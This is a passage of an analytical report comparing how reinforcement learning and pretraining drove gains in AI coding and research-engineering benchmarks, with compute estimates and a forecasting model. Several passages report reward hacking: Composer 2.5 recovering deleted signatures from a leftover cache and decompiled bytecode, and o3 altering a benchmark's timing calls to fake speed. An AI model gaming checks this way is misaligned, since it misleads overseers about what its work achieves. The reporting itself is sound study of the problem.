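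### Gains on the same starting model

The clearest evidence comes from developers who tested the same starting model with and without additional RL, or with different amounts of it. The last column of the table gives the proportional reduction in failed tasks, because gaining five points is harder at 90% than at 50%.

| Models compared | RL added | Benchmark | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
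| Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 | 20 times as much | SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9% | 65.9% | 21% |
| Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 | 20 times as much | Terminal-Bench | 40.0% | 47.9% | 13% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash after fine-tuning, and its RL-trained specialist | About 120,000 environments | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8% | 74.2% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code and SWE-1.7 | Not stated | SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 16% |
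| Kimi K2.7 Code and SWE-1.7 | Not stated | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 and SWE-2 | Not stated | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 38% |

On the two SWE-bench tests, models repair code in real repositories, and on Terminal-Bench they do varied tasks on a command line. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, develops the Kimi models, and Cognition develops the SWE models.

The Composer 1.5 comparison is the only one with a figure for how much RL compute increased. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a third-party summary of Cursor's announcement, reports a 20-fold increase. Cursor did not name the base model, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that a Cursor researcher avoided direct questions about it. If the 20-fold figure is right, each tenfold increase in RL compute added 6 to 7 points on the two public benchmarks and about 5 on Cursor's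 own. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a tenfold increase added about 16 points on competition mathematics.

Scores rise more slowly on a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the difference does not prove that RL works less well for coding. Composer 1.5 also gained a thinking mode and the ability to summarise its work, so some of its improvement came from more inference compute.

SWE-1.6 would be a useful second case because Cognition trained it from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, after expanding its infrastructure to allow about 100 times as much compute. But Baronio and colleagues report a score "11% higher" on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, without saying whether they mean percentage points. If SWE-1.5 had scored 40%, SWE-1.6 could have scored 51% or about 44%. The run was also unfinished and may not have used all the available compute.

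Cognition's later models show that RL can still improve a model that has already had a lot of it. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.7 extensively with RL, and Pan and colleagues argue that their further gains challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling". The gains show that Moonshot had not reached the limit, but Cognition changed both the recipe and the tasks, so there could still be a ceiling for any one combination of the two.

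Longer answers do not seem to explain all of these gains. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a reward R = S − λC, where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, C is the attempt's cost, and λ depends on how much effort the user asks for. Training with this reward raised Kimi K3's scores across the whole range of costs, which weakens the view that RL mainly teaches models to write more.

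### Gains that include a better starting model

When a developer changes the starting model, its published progress combines gains from the new model with gains from the developer's further training. Cognition tested each Kimi model before training it further, so readers can roughly separate the two in its figures.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.6 | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
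| FrontierCode 1.1 (Cognition's own) | 9.4% | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.7% | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |

The FrontierCode score rose by 40.6 points from SWE-1.6 to SWE-2. Cognition's RL on the two Kimi models contributed 18.0 of those points, and moving to better starting models contributed 22.6. On Terminal-Bench, RL contributed 13.3 points and the better starting models contributed 39.8. Before Cognition had trained it, Kimi K3 already scored higher than SWE-1.7 on all four benchmarks in Cognition's SWE-2 comparison.

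So choosing a better starting model mattered more than Cognition's own RL, but this does not show that pretraining mattered more than RL overall. Moonshot had used RL on both Kimi models, and K3 also has almost three times as many parameters as K2.7. The figures separate Cognition's contribution from Moonshot's, but they do not show how much of Moonshot's came from pretraining and how much from RL.

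Cursor built Composer 2 by continuing Kimi K2.5's pretraining on data that was mostly code and then applying RL. In Cursor's tests, the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, reached 79.8% and 69.3%.

Cursor tested whether the extra pretraining helped in a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Cursor continued pretraining the model with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL run. Versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards in RL. This result matches the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues and comes from real coding tasks, but three versions of one model are too few to estimate how much RL compute a given amount of pretraining compute can replace.

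Scores from different developers are hard to compare. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, about eight points more than Cursor measured. Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 is less than one point if Moonshot's figure is used. Cognition measured 71.6% for Composer 2.5, eight points below Cursor's figure. These gaps are as large as many of the gains from RL, so a before-and-after comparison is informative only if the same team ran both tests with the same software.

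### How large the RL share has become

Few developers disclose their RL share, and the available figures count different things.

| Model | Share of total training compute | What it counts | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | All post-training | Outside estimate |
| Qwen models, early 2026 | About 5% | All post-training | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4% to 17% | RL | Outside estimates |
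| Grok 4 | About 50% | RL | Chart shown by xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 50% | All post-training | Secondary report |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | Additional training and RL | Cursor |

The estimates for Gemini and Qwen come from SemiAnalysis. The figure for Composer 1.5 comes from Digital Applied, a marketing blog, which reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If the 20-fold increase in RL compute is also right and RL made up nearly all the post-training, Composer 1's RL used roughly 5% as much compute as pretraining. The increase would then have nearly doubled total training compute, making Composer 1.5 an early example of a model for which RL was a large share of that total.

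The 85% appears on Cursor's *Composer* page and includes continued pretraining, so it is an upper limit on the RL share. It also looks too high to be a share of FLOP. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the original K2 had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that were the other 15%, Cursor would have used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 8N FLOP per token, this would be enough for more than 300 million attempts of 200,000 tokens each, and any further pretraining that Moonshot did for K2.5 would raise the number.

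The 8N rule leaves out the extra arithmetic needed to process very long texts, so the true number of attempts could be several times lower, though still surprisingly large. Cursor's 85% figure would be easier to explain if it were measured in chip-hours, which usually give a larger RL share than FLOP. Cursor does not name the unit, so the figure is poor evidence of the RL share in FLOP.

A limited supply of tasks can keep reinforcement learning's share of compute low, as the example of MiMo-V2-Flash illustrates. The model has 15 billion active parameters and was pretrained on at least 26 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Xiaomi had made 16 attempts at each of its 120,000 coding tasks, with 200,000 tokens per attempt, it would have used about 2% as much compute as in pretraining. Matching pretraining would have taken about 50 times as many tasks or attempts per task.

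A small developer may have little chip time left for RL after pretraining. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American start-up Arcee used most of its time on a cluster of 2,048 chips for pretraining, which left time for only a short RL stage. Arcee treats the resulting model as a preliminary release.

### The supply of environments and exploited scoring

As a model improves, fewer of its training tasks remain hard enough to be useful. Composer began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor had to find and create harder ones mid-run. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cognition tripled its number of environments between SWE-1.7 and SWE-2.

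SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. A mock website for training agents costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them, which implies it spent several million dollars or more. Buyers can reuse an environment for later models, which lowers the cost per training run. Demand is highest for coding environments. SemiAnalysis believes some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to get their private repositories. It also reports that teams at Google DeepMind are particularly interested in environments for machine-learning tasks, which are closer to research engineering than ordinary bug fixes.

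Synthetic tasks are easier to produce, but they also make cheating easier. In one of Cursor's deleted-feature tasks, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a type checker, worked out its format, and recovered the signature of the deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. Training rewards these shortcuts as much as honest solutions, so the score rises while the model learns something other than the intended skill, and the compute used on those attempts is partly wasted.

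Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, and Cognition uses earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and repair weak graders. Both methods improve with better models, but better models are also better at cheating. This adds a difficulty that a scaling curve for mathematics would not show, because a mathematics answer offers fewer ways to exploit the grader than a whole software environment does.

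Models can also earn the reward without cheating but become worse to work with. Baronio and colleagues found that SWE-1.6 thought for too long and checked its work too much. It also tended to use shell commands instead of the standard search tools because they let it finish faster, but users then had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. Cursor saw Composer 2 start to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct such habits. A rising benchmark score can therefore overstate how useful a model has become.

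### Whether the gains carry over to other work

Xiaomi makes the strongest claim for transfer, reporting that RL on coding environments also improved MiMo-V2-Flash on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But its results for separate specialist models suggest that transfer is limited. Specialists trained with RL did best on mathematics, programming and tool use. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which depend heavily on knowledge, Xiaomi lists no specialist that beat the fine-tuned model they all started from. This fits Ord's expectation that RL deepens the skills it trains more than it broadens a model's abilities.

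Composer 2 also improved most on work that resembled its training. Cursor trained it in a close copy of the company's own software, and CursorBench consists of requests from the company's engineers. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on that benchmark, compared with about 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14 on Terminal-Bench. Composer 1.5's gain over Composer 1 was smaller on CursorBench than on either public test, so the benchmark does not always produce larger differences. Familiar tools and requests probably explain part of Composer 2's 25-point gain.

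Cognition checked that SWE-1.6's training tasks shared no repositories with SWE-Bench Pro, so the model's improvement on that benchmark carried over to unfamiliar code. SWE-2, which Cognition trained from Moonshot's Kimi K3, gained 5.8 points on both FrontierCode and the much harder Terminal-Bench 4. It nearly matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode but scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, about half of Fable 5.1's score. Kimi K3 already had most of this weakness before Cognition's RL, so the gap is not a sign that the RL failed to transfer. The weakness could come from Moonshot's pretraining or Moonshot's own RL.

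Researchers who train such models disagree about how far the transfer will go, or at least about how confident to be. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which models excel at everything people turn into an environment but still fall short in real use. Millidge considers this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman gives more weight to the models' weaknesses. He says that new models keep impressing people and then disappointing them, and that poor judgement or an inability to check their own work can hold up research even when they write far more code than a person could.

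Training on real use is one way to narrow the gap. Cursor treats users' responses to Composer as a reward and can release an updated version about every five hours. The signal is noisy, so training needs large batches. It suits work whose quality a user can judge quickly, which isn't true of most research experiments.

### Training the next model on solutions from RL

Barber and Denain reported that laboratories also reuse successful attempts as mid-training data. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI combines data from many programmes in this way. Zhipu AI increased the share of synthetic agent attempts in the later stages of GLM-5's mid-training, although it had filtered AI-written text out of at least part of the pretraining data. For fine-tuning, Zhipu kept attempts that contained mistakes but did not train the model to imitate the wrong steps, so that the model could learn to recover from errors.

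Xiaomi used specialised versions of its own models to write the answers for MiMo-V2-Flash's fine-tuning, so the score of 67.8% before RL may already include some benefit from earlier RL. If so, the coding specialist's 6.4-point gain understates what RL contributed. Xiaomi then trained the final model to imitate its specialists, and it scored 73.4%, keeping nearly 90% of the coding specialist's gain. Xiaomi also proposes repeating the cycle, using each improved model as the starting point for stronger specialists.

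## What tests of research engineering show about the two routes

Repairing repositories is only one part of AI research, so tests that more closely resemble the research are better evidence of what each route has contributed. These tests all show large gains since 2024, but their results are less consistent on whether the gains came from more pretraining or more RL.

### What the main tests measure

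| Test | Task | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (METR) | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a GPU program | A scale on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1 | Few tasks, each with a quick numerical score |
| Time horizon (METR) | Mostly software tasks that METR also gave to people | The length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Too few very long tasks |
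| MLE-bench (OpenAI) | 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle | Share of competitions in which the model would have won a medal | Tidy data, fixed goals and public solutions |
| PaperBench (OpenAI) | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | Weighted share of 8,316 small requirements that the model meets | Other people chose the experiments |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproducing code changes by OpenAI's employees | Share of changes that pass hidden tests | A person has already written the instructions |

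METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It estimates how long an expert needs for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.53. The model would then complete an eight-hour task 58% of the time and a 29-hour task 41% of the time. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is reliable on shorter work. It also doesn't mean that the model works alone for that long, because t counts the human's hours.

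The test is running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones in a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guesses that time horizons on such software tasks will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubts that colleagues can build enough tasks to measure them. When there are only a few very long tasks, small changes in them can move the estimate a lot.

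RE-Bench has a different problem, which is that its tasks give continual numerical feedback, and this suits a model that can try many variations quickly. In METR's original comparison, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. A model can also tamper with the scoring. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that o3 successfully altered the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts at the GPU task, for instance by replacing the timing calls so that the program seemed to run almost instantly. METR counts such attempts as failures.

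Results also depend heavily on the harness. When OpenAI launched PaperBench, o1 scored about 13% with a simple harness and about 24% with one that kept the model from stopping early. This gain required no further training and was larger than many new models bring.

### More pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 come closest to a controlled comparison, because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning RL, and o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

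| Model | Main difference from GPT-4o | Time horizon | Doublings over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | About 9 minutes | – |
| GPT-4.5 | More pretraining | About 30 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | Reasoning RL | About 39 minutes | 2.1 |
| o3 | About ten times as much RL as o1 | About 90 minutes | 3.3 |

GPT-4.5 made about half of o3's gain, measured in doublings. Its share was similar in the index scores Kaplan published (10 of 22 points), so pretraining improved research-engineering ability by more than a purely RL-based account would suggest.

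The two routes used very different amounts of compute, though. Under the same compute assumptions as in the index comparison, GPT-4.5's 1.7 doublings took an extra 100% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, o1's 2.1 doublings took an extra 1%, and o3's further 1.2 took another 9%. If the next tenfold increase in RL also gave 1.2 doublings, it would take an extra 90%, which is about as much compute per doubling as GPT-4.5's pretraining used. RL's compute advantage would therefore disappear at about the same point as it did on the general index.

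Other things changed besides training compute. o1 and o3 write much more before acting, and o3 learned to use tools while reasoning. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, so better fine-tuning may account for part of its gain. METR also revised its tasks between evaluations, and OpenAI warns that o3's figure is not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones. The task revisions could shift each estimate but are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

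OpenAI's test on its own pull requests favours RL much more strongly. Its set-up closely resembles the repository tasks that developers use for RL. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 each completed only around a tenth of the tasks, whereas o3 completed 44%. Neither the extra pretraining in GPT-4.5 nor the first round of reasoning RL in o1 made a visible difference.

Part of o3's jump probably reflects a better grasp of instructions and tool use rather than better research skill. o3-mini, a small reasoning model released between o1 and o3, did badly on this test, and OpenAI suspects that it misunderstood instructions and the format for calling tools. A model that can't operate the test harness fails however much it knows. RL with tools fixes this with little compute, and the score then rises towards what the model could already do. OpenAI also corrected some faulty grading before testing o3-mini, but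 estimates that this would have added only 1 to 5 points to the older models' scores.

PaperBench gives the opposite result. With high reasoning effort and no web browsing, o1 scored 23%, o4-mini 24% and o3 18%, so ten times as much RL produced no measurable improvement. This doesn't show that RL had stopped helping, because changing the harness alone had moved o1's score by 11 points. But PaperBench requires the longest chain of work of any of these tests, from reading a paper to running its experiments, and in early 2025 RL had not yet produced much progress on it.

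The earlier step from GPT-4o to o1 did raise scores on both of OpenAI's published benchmarks. On PaperBench, GPT-4o scored about 4% and o1 about 13% with the same simple harness. On MLE-bench, also with a shared harness, GPT-4o won medals in about 9% of competitions and o1-preview, an early version of o1, in about 17%. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, scored 21% on PaperBench with the same harness as o1. Persistence and competent tool use seem to have mattered at least as much as long reasoning.

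The same system card allows another comparison, between o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 49% | 20% |
| OpenAI PRs | 44% | 39% |
| Time horizon | About 90 minutes | About 75 minutes |
| PaperBench | 18% | 24% |

o4-mini knew far fewer facts but was nearly as good at research engineering. Stored knowledge of the kind that larger pretraining runs mostly add was therefore not the main limit on these tasks. The comparison can't show that pretraining was unimportant, because SimpleQA covers general knowledge and o4-mini may have seen just as much code. OpenAI may also have distilled some of its skill from a larger model.

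### Releases with and without a new base model

Outsiders have to infer which releases share a base model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* agrees with SemiAnalysis that GPT-4o was the base model for o1 and o3, and suggests that GPT-5.5 could be the base for a new generation. The clearest cases of an unchanged base model date from 2024 and 2025. In the 2026 comparisons, the base model either changed along with everything else or is unknown.

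| Comparison | Base model | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (2024–25) | Nearly the same loss | Horizon rose from about 18 to 55 minutes | Reasoning mode, longer answers, general post-training |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 (2025) | Little change in loss | Horizon rose from about 1.5 to 6 hours | Tool use, reasoning effort, METR's tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (2025–26) | Unknown | Horizon rose from 4 hours 50 minutes to 14 hours 30 minutes | METR's tasks, possibly answer length and tool training |
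| OpenAI's agents, March to October 2026 | Much lower loss | Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% | More RL, harness, spending, choice of tasks |
| Anthropic's earlier models to Mythos (2026) | Larger model | One-off jump on the capability index, on one reading | Post-training, answer length, tools |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers who devised the measure.

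In the first two rows, horizons tripled or quadrupled within about eight months while pretraining loss hardly changed. Post-training and longer answers can therefore produce very large gains in this ability without a better base model. The last two rows don't show whether a better base model can produce such gains without new RL, because nobody outside the companies has seen the new base models with the old RL, or the old base models with the new RL.

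If the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 had helped research engineering as much as the earlier growth of RL did, progress should have sped up noticeably. Claude's horizon had doubled about every five months between 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's about every four months between o3 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's internal results, converted to a horizon below, imply a doubling about every five months. This is a weak check because the conversion is crude and OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, so it rules out only a dramatic acceleration.

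The timing of the earlier speed-up suggests that RL caused it. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports a larger change, from roughly threefold annual growth before 2024 to tenfold, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable part of compute spending. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), shows no general slowdown yet. But OpenAI's base models were improving quickly by then, so the forecast may have been right about RL but wrong about the overall trend.

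### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program or a rubric can score. OpenAI has also measured how well agents do the work its researchers give them, using a method described in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier reads the record of each session, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The published graph leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes, which probably excludes a good deal of exploratory research.

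Success rose between January and July, but often with help. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) therefore counts tasks that agents completed unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Human time needed | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
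|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Applying METR's curve to the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The five-month doubling time comes from these estimates. Both horizons are based on only two points and a lot of extrapolation.

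These results do not isolate the effect of better models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could bias the trend either way. They might hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, or learn which jobs not to give them. The median researcher's daily AI use also rose, from more than $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes the later growth to several possible causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes to the harness. Some of the extra success may therefore come from inference compute.

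*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with the public trend. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the capability index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Although the extrapolation is not a METR measurement and 80% horizons are very sensitive to the slope of the curve, a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks, depend on private systems, and count as failures if a person has to step in. The gap also fits the view that RL has raised performance most on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

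In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. An agent that fails half the time can be worth having if its work is quick to check.

### Whether success follows what is easy to check

Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code (the software that runs finished models for users). The agents should do best where a program can check the result if RL produced their skill, and at work that is common in public text and code if pretraining did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's new judgement tasks, which allow a wider comparison. The middle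 columns are rough judgements.

| Task | Easy for a program to check? | Common in public text or code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Partly | No | 79% success |
| Writing inference and serving code | Mostly | Fairly | 25% success |
| Designing a new AI evaluation | No | Fairly | METR's staff found none useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | Yes | Worse than people |

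OpenAI's two figures fit neither explanation. Serving code is easier to test than a judgement about a training run, and public examples of it are much easier to find than logs from frontier training, so under either explanation agents should score higher on serving code than on monitoring. They scored lower, more likely because serving code is harder. Monitoring often means comparing a few curves with a known pattern and reporting that nothing is wrong. Serving code has to work inside a large private system, on particular chips and under heavy load, where one mistake can ruin the result. The comparison also doesn't control for task length, so the 54-point difference is weak evidence of how the agents acquired either skill.

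The results on METR's tasks fit the RL explanation better. The web contains a great deal of philosophical argument, including people's assessments of one another's arguments, but pretraining on it has not brought models up to human performance. Papers about evaluations are also plentiful, yet models' proposals for evaluations fall short of what METR's staff consider useful. Both results are only suggestive, because most human proposals may also fall short of that standard. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work and wants much more evidence.

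OpenAI reports that agents excel at fixing problems with its internal research infrastructure. Attendance at several teams' help sessions has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Public text can't contain much about these systems, but an agent can usually tell at once whether a repair worked. RL on coding environments trains agents to try something, read the error and try again. Pretraining still supplies the general knowledge of software that makes the first guess sensible, and internal documentation may supply the rest of what the agent needs to know.

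A better test would use tasks of similar length that vary in how checkable and how familiar they are. For instance, researchers could compare a well-known algorithm with an obscure one, each with and without tests. None of the company figures separates the two factors this way.

### Choosing experiments and judging unclear results

OpenAI sorts its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The benchmarks mostly test building and running. PaperBench also tests some analysis, but the agent is replicating a paper that already specifies what to try and what result to expect. So a model could score 100% on all five benchmarks and still waste a month of compute on an experiment that an experienced researcher would not have started.

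Agents used inside OpenAI show the same gap. High-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the tokens they write. That share understates planning's importance, since a decision that redirects a team may take one sentence, but OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The automated "research intern" it claims to have built handles well-defined tasks under human direction. Lorica notes that even the more favourable evidence from Anthropic comes largely from tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate of a doubled pace may therefore not apply to more complex work.

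Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, does not consider the companies' published data strong evidence that AI is about to automate the whole job of an AI researcher (Lambert, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, 2026). Denain spoke in September, before the OpenAI figures for October, but those figures cover tasks of at most eight hours that a person had already defined.

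The sources explain why RL has trouble supplying research judgement more clearly than they explain what will supply it. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that RL is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Under the information limit, a thousand month-long projects, each scored as a success or failure, would supply at most a thousand bits while using a thousand projects' worth of compute. A laboratory could score intermediate results instead, but somebody would first have to know which ones were promising.

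Pretraining also has a data problem, because published papers mostly describe experiments that worked and seldom explain why the researchers abandoned the alternatives. A laboratory could use its internal records in mid-training, since they contain many more such decisions, but a model trained on them would more readily learn to imitate the researchers' judgement than to improve on it.

The Decoder suggests that GPT-5.5's stronger base model makes later reasoning training more efficient, which would combine the two routes. For this to improve research judgement, skills learned on checkable work would have to carry over to decisions that no program can score. METR's evaluation-design task is so far the most direct test of whether they do.

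## What the split means for estimates of the compute needed

To estimate the compute needed, forecasters choose a target capability and estimate how much training would reach it. They usually use four inputs: the training compute that would be enough with current methods, the rate at which better methods reduce that amount, the price of compute, and how much developers will spend. Multiplying the compute a developer can afford by the gain from better methods gives "effective compute". The forecast date is the year in which effective compute passes the requirement.

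The LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* gives a rule of thumb that ten times the training compute roughly quintuples the length of tasks AI can do. Suppose AI could do the stated share of research once its 50% time horizon reached a working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 14.5 hours, so the horizon would have to grow 11.5-fold. That is about one and a half fivefold steps, which would take about 33 times the compute used for Opus 4.6. The one-month target is a guess, and the rule includes any gains from better methods over the same years in the effect of compute.

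Most estimates of the compute needed counted only pretraining compute, because pretraining was almost all of training until late 2024. Forecasters also had published scaling laws for pretraining and could use the hundredfold increases in compute between GPT generations as a yardstick. They have nothing comparable for RL, because the leading laboratories rarely disclose how much RL compute a model used.

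### How reinforcement learning enters the estimate

The simplest correction is to add RL FLOP to the pretraining total. If RL takes half of all training compute, this doubles the total, a small change for estimates that span several factors of ten. How much capability the added compute produces matters more.

A forecaster can also express the gain from RL as the multiple of pretraining compute that would have given the same result. The LessWrong commentator Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 about 3 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, that increase added 10 points on Anthropic's capability index. At the same rate, matching o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much pretraining compute. The same calculation with time horizons gives a multiplier of about 90. But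 if GPT-4.5 used only twice GPT-4o's compute, both multipliers fall to 4 or 5. All of these multipliers include the benefit of o3's longer answers.

A fixed multiplier lowers the compute requirement once, which brings forward the date it is met without changing how fast capability rises afterwards. A multiplier that keeps growing also makes capability rise faster, and RL's multiplier grew very quickly while RL was a tiny part of training. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the recent gain came from that low starting point and cannot happen again.

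### A model with two routes

The following model is an illustration and not a fit to data. Suppose capability rises by a points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P, and by b points for each tenfold increase in RL compute R:

capability = constant + a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ R

With a fixed total, a developer should move compute towards RL until the last unit adds as much there as it would in pretraining. The last unit's value is proportional to a/P in pretraining and to b/R in RL. Setting the two equal gives

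best RL share = R / (P + R) = b / (a + b)

Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which means that 6b = 2a. So b is a third of a, and the best RL share is 25%. This is close to the 20 to 28% from Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

If the developer keeps this split and multiplies its total compute by F, capability rises by (a + b) log₁₀ F. To match the gain from ten times more pretraining compute alone, F must be 10^(a/(a + b)) = 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The exact split has a fairly small effect, since a developer that put half of its compute into RL instead of a quarter would need only about 14% more compute to reach the same capability.

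The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The developer initially devotes a quarter of its compute to RL in every row except those with no RL or equal returns.

| Assumption about RL | Total compute to match 10 times more pretraining | To match 100 times more | To match 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Ord's estimate | 5.6 | 32 | 178 |
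| RL scales as well as pretraining | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| RL adds nothing beyond its current level | 7.8 | 75 | 750 |
| Returns to RL grow with pretraining | 5.1 | 22 | 87 |
| Only RL can grow | 251 | 250,000 | 250 million |

If RL saturates, the estimate moves most of the way back to the pretraining-only figure, and the RL share falls to about 3% after the first step. In the row with growing returns, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raises b by a third of its starting value, roughly the proportion in the chess results. This makes little difference to the compute requirement over one step but halves it over three. The best RL share would also rise to about 31% once both kinds of compute had grown a hundredfold.

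The last row shows that the discouraging millionfold figure applies only to a developer that cannot expand pretraining. A developer that can expand both pretraining and reinforcement learning needs 32 times more compute for the same gain.

#### The gain from a low base

In the model, a developer that raises the RL share of its compute from 1% to 25%, with no increase in total compute, gains as much as it would from 2.2 times more pretraining. A shift from 0.01% to 25% is equivalent to about ten times more pretraining. A developer can make this gain only once, because 25% is already the best split.

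Extrapolating from such a period underestimates the compute needed. Suppose pretraining compute grows tenfold while RL compute rises from 1% of pretraining compute to a third of it. Capability then rises by about 1.64a for each tenfold increase in total compute, but by only 1.33a once the split is stable. A forecaster who used the earlier rate would expect reaching a target 4a above the present to take a 270-fold increase in compute, when it would actually take a 1,000-fold increase.

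#### What the published figures imply for b/a

OpenAI's models give a rough check on Ord's ratio. The tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points on Anthropic's index and 1.2 doublings of the time horizon. GPT-4.5's extra pretraining added 10 points and 1.7 doublings. If GPT-4.5 used ten times more pretraining compute, b/a is 0.65 on the index and 0.7 on time horizons, and matching the gain from ten times more pretraining takes about four times more total compute. If it used only twice as much, b/a is about 0.2 on both, and matching that gain takes about seven times more total compute.

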